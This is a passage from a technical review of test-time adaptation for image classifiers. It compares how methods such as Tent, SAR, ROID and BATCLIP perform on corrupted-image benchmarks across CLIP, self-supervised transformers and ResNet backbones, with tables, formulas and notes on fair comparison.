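| Tent | 75.4% | −4% | 56.1% | 7% | 93.9% | 53.5% |
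| ETA | 69.1% | 11% | 53.8% | 14% | 88.4% | 77.7% |
| SAR | 70.0% | 9% | 54.9% | 11% | 69.9% | 60.7% |
| DeYO | 71.3% | 6% | 54.3% | 13% | 99.7% | 55.9% |
| CMF | 66.1% | 18% | 50.6% | 23% | 59.3% | 41.8% |
| ROID | 65.7% | 19% | 51.4% | 21% | 58.4% | 41.7% |

With shuffled images, the best methods improve the accuracy of CLIP's ViT-B/16 by about 8 points. That is useful, but small for a model that is only 26.2% accurate before adaptation. The older supervised ViT-Base in the survey of online methods starts at 36.8%, yet ROID gained 16.5 points on it, twice its gain on CLIP. So a model pretrained on a huge dataset can still have low accuracy before adaptation, and low starting accuracy doesn't guarantee a large gain.

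The larger CLIP model gains at least as much as the smaller one with four of the six methods, and closes a larger share of the gap with all six. Döbler and colleagues find that gains shrink as CLIP grows, to about 1 point for the even larger ViT-H/14, but that figure is an average over all their datasets, and on many of them CLIP makes few mistakes that adaptation could fix. For example, ROID left the error on ordinary ImageNet unchanged at 31.7%.

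When the images arrive in class order, Tent, ETA and DeYO do very badly on ViT-B/16. ROID and CMF do better than they do on shuffled images because they estimate which classes are common in the current stream and adjust the predictions accordingly, using information that a shuffled stream wouldn't contain.

Changing the text helps less, because a better description can't restore an image vector that corruption has already damaged. Using many phrases per class instead of one lowered the ViT-B/16's error on ImageNet-C from 75.5% to 73.8%. Test-time prompt tuning, which starts from a single phrase and learns a better one for each image, lowered it only to 75.1%.

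### Confident mistakes

*Bridging CLIP with DINO* (2026), a paper on adapting CLIP with help from a model trained only on images, offers an explanation for the small gains. It argues that CLIP preserves less of the fine visual structure needed to recognize corrupted images and relies instead on what it has learned from text. As a result, CLIP makes mistakes with very high confidence, and entropy minimization then reinforces them.

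*BATCLIP* (2024) gives direct evidence of this problem. Its method, also called BATCLIP, updates both of CLIP's encoders. It averages the image vectors of each predicted class, moves each average toward the text vector for that class, and pushes the averages of different classes apart. It also minimizes entropy. The paper tests different combinations of these parts on CLIP's ViT-B/16 to see what each contributes.

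With entropy minimization alone, accuracy on ImageNet-C averaged 24.0%. Accuracy fell to about 1% on all three kinds of noise, but on motion blur and pixelation it was slightly higher than with the full method, which adds two other terms. Those terms raised accuracy on Gaussian noise from 0.9% to 19.3% and the average to 30.7%. Entropy minimization can therefore help CLIP on some corruptions, but it needs something to prevent collapse on the others.

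BATCLIP keeps most of its benefit when the text encoder is frozen, reaching 29.9% accuracy. Döbler and colleagues similarly found that updating the text encoder made Tent worse by 1.8 points on average and improved ROID by only 0.2.

*BATCLIP* also compares methods on a smaller CLIP transformer, ViT-B/32. These are accuracies at severity 5:

| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
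| No adaptation | 59.0% | 31.8% | 23.2% |
| Tent | 56.4% | 31.6% | 24.1% |
| Robust pseudo-labeling | 56.5% | 30.0% | 23.6% |
| SAR | 65.1% | 37.8% | 28.1% |
| BATCLIP | 68.3% | 37.6% | 27.4% |

Robust pseudo-labeling, which worked well on the Instagram ResNeXt-101 and EfficientNet-L2, does almost nothing for CLIP on ImageNet-C and harms it on the two smaller benchmarks. This weakens the claim that self-learning helps regardless of pretraining, but the comparison isn't quite fair. The ImageNet-C test had only 5,000 images per corruption, a tenth of the usual number, and the researchers largely took settings from existing code for ordinary classifiers. SAR slightly outperformed BATCLIP on ImageNet-C under the same conditions, so some learning was possible.

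SigLIP, a newer image-and-text model, shows a similar pattern. The 877-million-parameter version tested is 82.0% accurate on clean ImageNet but 35.4% on ImageNet-C. Tent raised ImageNet-C accuracy to 37.6%, SAR to 39.6% and BATCLIP to 40.1%. BATCLIP's gain, the largest, closes only 10% of the gap between clean and corrupted accuracy. The batches held just eight images, which particularly disadvantages BATCLIP because it needs several images to form reliable class averages.

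The same models gained a little on ImageNet-ES, which contains pictures taken under real changes in lighting and camera settings. With the lights on and automatic exposure, BATCLIP raised the accuracy of CLIP's ViT-B/16 from 50.9% to 53.8%. But with the lights off and manual settings, SAR lowered it from 60.8% to 59.6%.

Results are more encouraging for object detection, where a model has to locate the objects in a picture as well as name them. In *Test-Time Adaptive Object Detection with Foundation Model* (2025), Grounding DINO, a detector pretrained on images and text, had an AP50 of 44.8 on a corrupted version of the Pascal detection benchmark without adaptation. This was about as good as the best earlier detector after adaptation. AP50 combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are right. The paper's method then raised the score to 56.2, so adaptation still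 helped a lot even with a better starting model.

### Fewer classes than expected

Adaptation methods designed for CLIP can also hurt performance when their assumptions about the classes are wrong. *Realistic Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (Zanella, Fuchs and colleagues, 2025) varied the number of classes in each batch, using 11 datasets without synthetic corruption. CLIP's ViT-B/16 averaged 65.2% accuracy on these datasets.

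TransCLIP, a method that groups similar images and compares the groups with CLIP's original predictions, raised accuracy to 70.3% when it processed each dataset all at once. With batches of 64 images from one to four classes, it lowered accuracy to 38.9%. Another method, designed for few classes, reached 68.5% in those small batches but 29.5% on whole datasets.

Their own method, StatA, holds each class near its text vector unless there is good evidence for moving it. The new center of class $k$ is

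$$\mu_k=\beta_k v_k+(1-\beta_k)\,t_k,\qquad \beta_k=\frac{n_k}{n_k+1}$$

where $v_k$ is the average vector of the images assigned to the class and $n_k$ is their number. The text vector counts as much as one image. This is the same kind of blending that Schneider and colleagues used for BN statistics, with text taking the place of the stored values. If no images belong to a class, its center stays where it was.

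StatA gained 4.7 points on whole datasets, 5.1 in batches with one to four classes, and between 1.7 and 4.2 in online streams. Tent's average changed by less than a point in every stream. Zanella and colleagues suggest that Tent struggles because CLIP's transformer has no BN layers. That probably isn't the full explanation, since Tent can gain many points on supervised transformers without BN. The images in their experiments also had no corruption for Tent to correct.

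StatA's gains didn't carry over to corrupted images. With CLIP's ViT-B/32, *BATCLIP* reports that StatA reached 22.4% accuracy on ImageNet-C at its better setting, compared with 23.2% without adaptation. StatA moves the class centers to fit the image vectors but doesn't change the image encoder. If corruption has mixed up the vectors of different classes, moving the centers can do little to separate them.

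### Self-supervised transformers

Self-supervised models learn from images without labels or captions, so testing them shows whether CLIP's difficulties come only from its use of text. In *When Test-Time Adaptation Meets Self-Supervised Models*, Han, Park and colleagues (2025) adapted three of these models, DINO, iBOT and MoCo, and compared them with a supervised transformer. All four are ViT-B/16 networks.

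A self-supervised network has no classifier, so the researchers made one by averaging its features over the labeled images in each ImageNet class. A new image gets the class whose average is closest to its features. This classifier requires no further training but is much less accurate on clean images than a supervised one.

The table shows error rates at severity 5, again with no resets between corruptions. AWS is Han and colleagues' own method.

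| Pretraining | Clean | Before | Tent | SAR | AWS | Share of gap closed, SAR | Share of gap closed, AWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 16.4% | 55.8% | 51.0% | 45.2% | 39.4% | 27% | 42% |
| DINO | 36.9% | 69.2% | 67.3% | 66.6% | 53.0% | 8% | 50% |
| iBOT | 34.1% | 68.0% | 67.5% | 67.1% | 48.1% | 3% | 59% |
| MoCo | 40.0% | 76.5% | 76.6% | 75.4% | 69.5% | 3% | 19% |

SAR gains 10.6 points on the supervised network and at most 2.6 on the others, although the others start with more errors. The learning rate probably doesn't explain the difference, because Han and colleagues considered four rates for the self-supervised models. They found that in these models, low entropy, which Tent and SAR rely on, is a poor indicator of correct predictions, and pseudo-labels are less accurate.

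AWS relies less on any single prediction. It treats two images as similar if they share a likely class, treats them as different if even their longer lists of likely classes don't overlap, and ignores uncertain pairs. It also keeps the new features close to the original ones and lets the adapted and original models learn from each other. AWS closes half of DINO's gap and more than half of iBOT's, so these networks can gain substantially from adaptation despite the weak results from Tent and SAR.

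Some of AWS's improvement could come from learning ImageNet's classes better, since the starting classifier is crude, but the results on brightened images suggest that this contributes little. Increased brightness barely affects these networks, and AWS lowered DINO's error on it only from 38.1% to 37.0%. On Gaussian noise, AWS lowered the error from 85.7% to 65.9%.

Rusak and colleagues had already adapted a smaller DINO transformer, ViT-S/16, by continuing DINO's own self-supervised training on the corrupted images instead of minimizing entropy. The mCE fell from 62.3 to 51.8 when they updated only a small set of scale and shift parameters, and to 43.5 when they updated every weight. A training objective that suits the backbone seems to matter more here than whether the pretraining used labels.

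Comparing DINO with CLIP also supports the idea that text supervision gives weaker protection against corruption. CLIP's ViT-B/16 is more accurate than DINO on clean images (68.3% against 63.1%) but less accurate on corrupted ones (26.2% against 30.8%). Dataset size can't explain DINO's advantage, because the DINO transformer that Rusak and colleagues used was pretrained on ImageNet's images, far fewer than CLIP's. Neither they nor Han and colleagues tested DINOv2 or DINOv3, later versions pretrained on far more images, so these results can't separate the effect of DINO's training objective from any effect of a much larger dataset.

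## Do methods tuned on ResNet-50 carry over to other backbones?

Settings that work on one ResNet-50 often fail on other backbones, and sometimes on another ResNet-50. But the methods that carry over best gain about as many points from learning on a vision transformer as on a ResNet-50 with batch normalization (BN). When a method helps little or does harm on a transformer, the method or its settings are often the cause, not the backbone.

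### What has to change on a transformer

Researchers designed most of the standard methods for BN networks, so running one on a transformer means editing it. In their survey of online methods, Wang and colleagues followed four rules:

1. Where the original updates BN layers, update the layer normalization (LN) layers.
2. Drop any step that mixes stored statistics with test statistics.
3. Where the method needs a feature vector for each image, use the class token.
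4. Remove anything else that can't run.

The edited method may do much less than the original. On a transformer, for example, Tent has no stored statistics to replace, so only its learned updates are left. RoTTA loses its special BN layer, which keeps a running estimate of the test statistics, so its gain of less than half a point on the survey's ViT-Base comes from only part of the method.

The choice of which weights to update also matters. CoTTA and MEMO normally update the whole network, and the survey compares this with updating only LN. On CIFAR-10-C, MEMO had 21.2% error when it updated only LN and 90.0% when it updated everything, which is no better than guessing among ten classes. CoTTA's error was 24.7% with LN-only updates and 52.5% with full updates. The learning rate may explain part of this, since a rate that suits a few scales and shifts can be too high for a whole transformer.

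Learning rates are also hard to compare between optimizers. Plain gradient descent (SGD) multiplies the gradient by the learning rate, so small gradients produce small steps. Adam, another common optimizer, rescales the gradient so that each parameter moves by roughly the learning rate at every step. The survey's default was Adam with a rate of 0.001. These are its ImageNet-C error rates with other choices, on a ViT-Base with 63.2% error before adaptation:

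| Method | Adam, 0.001 | Adam, 0.0001 | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 77.7% | 55.1% | 67.8% |
| Conj-CE | 61.0% | 50.6% | 47.6% |
| SAR | 52.7% | 54.8% | 54.0% |
| ROID | 46.7% | 56.0% | 93.8% |

ROID is the best of the four methods in the first column and by far the worst in the last. Giving every method the same optimizer and learning rate determines which method does best here, so the comparison may not be fair.

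### Settings from one ResNet-50

Boudiaf, Mueller and colleagues (2022), in *Parameter-free Online Test-time Adaptation*, tested whether settings carry over. They tuned each method on the original ResNet-50 released by Microsoft, using 12 scenarios that varied in images, class balance and stream order. They kept the settings with the best average accuracy and applied them to seven new scenarios.

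They then used the same settings on other backbones, including two more ResNet-50s, one from torchvision and one trained with SimCLR, a self-supervised method. The table shows average accuracy over the seven scenarios with batches of 16. LAME is the researchers' own method.

| Backbone | No adaptation | Tent | Pseudo-labels | SHOT-IM | LAME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, original | 52.1% | 49.7% | 52.2% | 52.1% | 55.7% |
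| ResNet-50, torchvision | 53.4% | 28.5% | 45.5% | 50.8% | 57.7% |
| ResNet-50, SimCLR | 47.7% | 37.0% | 47.7% | 47.6% | 51.5% |
| ResNet-18 | 47.3% | 28.6% | 33.1% | 43.0% | 51.5% |
| ResNet-101 | 54.9% | 53.0% | 55.2% | 55.0% | 58.8% |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 62.7% | 53.3% | 59.6% | 59.6% | 66.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 67.7% | 54.0% | 69.9% | 65.3% | 71.2% |

Tent loses 13.7 points on the transformer but 24.9 on the torchvision ResNet-50, which has the same architecture and normalization as the original ResNet-50 used for tuning. The two ResNet-50s are 1.3 points apart before adaptation and 21.2 points apart after it, and a change of normalization can't explain why the gap widens. Pseudo-labeling gains 2.2 points on the transformer but only 0.1 on the original ResNet-50.

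These averages don't measure gains on ImageNet-C. Only two of the seven scenarios contain synthetic corruptions, and three feed the network related images in a row, such as frames from one video. The search for settings was also coarse, using Adam with learning rates of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. Tent failed on the survey's transformer at the lowest of these rates. Including lower rates might have turned up settings that carry over better.

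The test stream matters as much as the backbone. When Boudiaf and colleagues tuned Tent for one of the 12 scenarios and used the same settings in another, accuracy was as much as 66 points lower than with no adaptation.

### Changing the predictions instead of the weights

LAME avoids learning rates altogether because it leaves the network unchanged. It adjusts the predictions for a batch so that images with similar features get similar labels. Let $q_i$ be the network's class probabilities for image $i$ and $z_i$ the adjusted ones. LAME minimizes

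$$\sum_i \mathrm{KL}(z_i\,\|\,q_i)-\sum_{i,j}w_{ij}\,z_i^{\top}z_j$$

The first term, a measure of the difference between two distributions, keeps the new predictions close to the old ones. In the second term, $w_{ij}$ is 1 if two images are near neighbors in the network's feature space and 0 otherwise, so the term rewards agreement between neighbors. LAME solves this by repeating one update until the values settle:

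$$z_{ik}\;\propto\;q_{ik}\,\exp\Big(\sum_j w_{ij}\,z_{jk}\Big)$$

Suppose the network gives an image a probability of 0.45 for cat and 0.55 for dog, and its three neighbors each have 0.9 for cat and 0.1 for dog. The update multiplies the cat probability by $e^{2.7}\approx14.9$ and the dog probability by $e^{0.3}\approx1.35$. After rescaling, the cat probability is 0.90.

LAME works if neighbors usually show the same thing, as frames from one video do. It gained between 3.5 and 4.4 points on every backbone in the table, so its settings carried over well. But in a shuffled batch of 64 images from 1,000 classes, an image has about a 6% chance of sharing its class with any other image in the batch. Its neighbors then usually belong to other classes, and LAME can make predictions for images of different classes more alike.

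LAME therefore doesn't help with the usual ImageNet-C stream. Boudiaf and colleagues found that it did up to about half a point worse than no adaptation on ordinary shuffled images. Yu and colleagues measured a drop from 18.2% to 18.0% with a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C. *Universal Test-time Adaptation through Weight Ensembling, Diversity Weighting, and Prior Correction* (Marsden, Döbler and Yang, 2023) reports a much larger drop, from 18.0% to 6.5%. Yu and colleagues had tuned their methods on one of the corruptions, which may account for the difference.

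### The same tricks on three backbones

In *Bag of Tricks for Fully Test-Time Adaptation*, Mounsaveng, Chiaroni and colleagues (2023) added the same improvements to Tent on three backbones. They filtered out uncertain images, gave more weight to images from rarely predicted classes, and divided the network's scores by a temperature to soften its predictions. For the BN network, they also used batch renormalization, which combines the current batch's statistics with running averages from earlier test batches.

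These are accuracies on ImageNet-C at severity 5:

| Backbone | Tent, batch of 16 | Tent, batch of 1 | All tricks, batch of 16 | All tricks, batch of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BN ResNet-50 | 39.4% | 0.1% | 46.9% | 20.3% |
| GN ResNet-50 | 24.2% | 23.9% | 46.5% | 39.7% |
| ViT-Base (LN) | 51.0% | 50.9% | 59.8% | 55.2% |

With plain Tent and batches of 16, the group-normalized (GN) ResNet-50 is 15 points behind the BN one. With all the tricks, the gap is 0.4 points. Most of the 15-point gap therefore comes from Tent's problems on GN, not from a limit on how accurate the GN network can become.

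Class weighting makes the biggest difference on the GN network. With batches of 16, the filter and temperature together raise Tent's accuracy there to only 26.9%, while replacing the filter with class weighting raises it to 46.4%. On the transformer, the same replacement raises accuracy from 57.6% to 59.3%. This fits the earlier finding that Tent fails on the GN network largely because its predictions drift toward a few classes.

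The best temperature carried over between backbones, but the best entropy threshold for the filter didn't. Mounsaveng and colleagues searched for the best temperature separately on three backbones and got 1.2 each time. The best threshold varied with the backbone and the batch size, and smaller batches needed a stricter threshold than the one recommended for batches of 64.

The class weighting also assumed that each batch contains more than one image. It divides each image's weight by the batch total, so with one image per batch the weight is always 1 and the method becomes ordinary Tent. Keeping the weights of a couple of earlier images fixed this and raised accuracy on the GN network from 23.9% to 38.9%. So a method written for batches may still fail on a GN network, even though the network can process images one at a time.

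### A method that carries over

ROID, the method from Marsden and colleagues, updates only normalization parameters, whether they belong to BN, GN or LN layers. It resembles Tent but uses a different confidence loss and weights each image by two quantities:

$$w_{\text{div}}=1-\cos(\hat y,\bar y),\qquad w_{\text{cert}}=-H(\hat y)$$

Here $\hat y$ is the network's prediction for the image, $\bar y$ is a running average of recent predictions, and $H$ is entropy. The first weight is high for an image unlike the ones the network has recently predicted, and the second is high for a confident prediction. ROID rescales both to run from 0 to 1 and combines them as

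$$w=\exp\!\left(\frac{w_{\text{div}}\,w_{\text{cert}}}{\tau}\right),\qquad\tau=\tfrac13$$

It ignores images with below-average diversity. Among the rest, one image can count up to about 20 times as much as another.

The rescaling helps ROID carry over to other backbones. SAR's filter uses a fixed entropy threshold, so more images pass it when a checkpoint is generally more confident. ROID compares images with one another, so it depends less on a checkpoint's overall confidence or the number of classes.

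After each batch, ROID also moves the weights slightly back toward their original values $\theta_0$:

$$\theta_{t+1}=0.99\,\theta_t+0.01\,\theta_0$$

If later batches stopped pushing the weights away, this would halve their distance from the original values in about 69 batches.

Marsden and colleagues used one set of settings, taken mostly from Tent, on all three backbones in the next table, which shows error rates on ImageNet-C at severity 5 with no resets between corruptions. The points gained from learning are relative to the 68.6% error with new BN statistics for the ResNet-50, and to the unadapted error for the transformers.

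| Method | ResNet-50 (BN) | Swin-B (LN) | ViT-B/16 (LN) | Points from learning, ResNet-50 | Swin-B | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 82.0% | 64.0% | 60.2% | – | – | – |
| Tent | 62.6% | 64.0% | 54.5% | 6.0 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| SAR | 61.9% | 63.7% | 51.7% | 6.7 | 0.3 | 8.5 |
| CoTTA | 63.1% | 59.3% | 77.0% | 5.5 | 4.7 | −16.8 |
| RoTTA | 67.3% | 62.7% | 58.3% | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
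| EATA | 58.0% | 52.8% | 49.8% | 10.6 | 11.2 | 10.4 |
| ROID | 54.5% | 47.0% | 45.0% | 14.1 | 17.0 | 15.2 |

ROID gains 27.5 points on the ResNet-50, almost twice its gain on the ViT. New BN statistics provide 13.4 of those points, and the remaining 14.1 are slightly less than ROID's gain on either transformer. EATA's gains from learning are almost the same on all three backbones. Subtracting the gain from new statistics isolates the effect of learning only approximately, because learning works much better on a BN network once those statistics are in place. Even so, these results give little reason to think that transformers have less to gain from learning.

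Tent and SAR gain almost nothing on Swin but several points on the ViT. Both backbones use LN, so LN alone can't be why they fail on Swin. CoTTA's result on the ViT averages very uneven runs, with a standard deviation of 13.3 points, so the method seems unstable there rather than consistently bad.

ROID also lowered the ImageNet-C error of all 31 networks that Marsden and colleagues tried. Thirteen ResNets, DenseNets and similar BN networks recovered 42% to 53% of the accuracy they had lost to corruption. Eight LN transformers recovered 26% to 37%. But nine other BN networks, mostly small and designed for phones, recovered only 23% to 38%, so BN doesn't guarantee that a network will recover much of its lost accuracy.

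Marsden and colleagues directly tested one of ROID's settings by varying the 0.99 in the last formula. They found that 0.99 was the best value for the ResNet-50 and Swin. The ViT did best with slightly higher values, but was only 0.3 points worse with 0.99.

The group that ran these tests also designed ROID, but the survey of online methods found a large gain for ROID too, with batches of 16. In the survey, ROID failed on single images. Marsden and colleagues avoid this failure by adding up the gradients from many images before each update. On ImageNet-R, their ViT had 44.1% error with this step and 44.2% with ordinary batches of 64, and peak memory use fell from 10.9 to 0.7 gigabytes. The survey deliberately left this step out. On a BN network, adding up gradients isn't equivalent to using a larger batch, because the network needs the whole batch to compute its statistics.

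### What one backbone can't show

In their main ImageNet-C comparison, Yu and colleagues rank 13 methods using only a ResNet-50. The ranking is useful for choosing a method for a similar network, but it may not hold for others. For example, CoTTA raises the ResNet-50's accuracy from 18.2% to 38.9%, but it seriously hurt the performance of the ViT that Marsden and colleagues tested. BN statistics adaptation gains 13.5 points in Yu and colleagues' benchmark, but an LN network can't use it.

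Even on the ResNet-50, the ranking partly reflects how fast each method learns. With ten passes through the test images instead of one, CoTTA reached 46.6%, better than SAR's result after one pass. Yu and colleagues also tuned their settings on Gaussian noise, one of the 15 test corruptions.

The number of images available could also change a comparison between backbones. *BoTTA* (Danilowski, Chatterjee and Ghosh, 2025) is a benchmark for phones and other small devices, with a ResNet-26, a ResNet-50 and a ViT. Each model adapts to a small set of images and then stays fixed while it labels new ones. In these tests, many recent methods struggled with so few images and didn't generalize to classes missing from the adaptation set.

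A short adaptation period should favor BN networks, which improve quickly once their normalization statistics are updated, while Tent's small updates need many batches to help a transformer. A method tested on a few hundred images could therefore seem to depend on BN even if it would work well on a transformer given 50,000.

### Choosing settings without labels

A deployed model has no labels for tuning, and entropy is a poor substitute. Boudiaf and colleagues ran Tent at three learning rates on images sorted by class. Entropy fell at all three rates, but accuracy collapsed at two, so choosing the rate with the lowest entropy could easily select one where accuracy had collapsed.

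The mix of predicted classes gives a better warning. Marsden and colleagues compare the true share of each class, $p_i$, with the share of predictions it receives, $\hat p_i$:

$$d=\frac12\sum_i|p_i-\hat p_i|$$

The error rate can't be lower than $d$. If 1,000 classes are equally common and the network assigns 70% of the images to one of them, at least 69.9% of its predictions must be wrong. Calculating $d$ requires only the class shares, not a label for each image, but in deployment we would have to know or assume those shares. Predictions can still be wrong when $d$ is low, so we can use $d$ to rule out a collapsed model but not to pick the best settings.

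Tuning on one type of image may not protect against collapse on another. Marsden and colleagues ran Tent with the settings that helped their ViT on ImageNet-C, but on a stream of clip art, infographics, paintings, photographs and sketches. The ViT's average error rose from 53.6% to 84.0%, while the ResNet-50's fell from 58.8% to 52.9%. ROID reduced the ViT's error to 45.0%.

### What a fair test would hold fixed

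A fair comparison would give each method the same amount of tuning on each backbone, rather than the same learning rate. Researchers would tune on labeled images with corruptions that don't appear in the test, and their search would include the settings that each method's designers recommend. This would measure how much each backbone can gain. To measure how well a method carries over, they could then run it on every backbone with settings tuned on only one.

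A comparison across backbones should use the same batch size, number and order of images, and rule for resetting the model. For BN networks, it should separately report the gain from new normalization statistics. Isolating the effect of normalization would also require networks with otherwise the same architecture and training.

Of these studies, the one by Mounsaveng and colleagues comes closest to the tuning this question calls for. They chose settings for each backbone using four corruptions that weren't in the test. But the backbones were trained with different recipes. The results also leave out accuracy before adaptation, so they show how the methods rank on each backbone but not how much each backbone gained.
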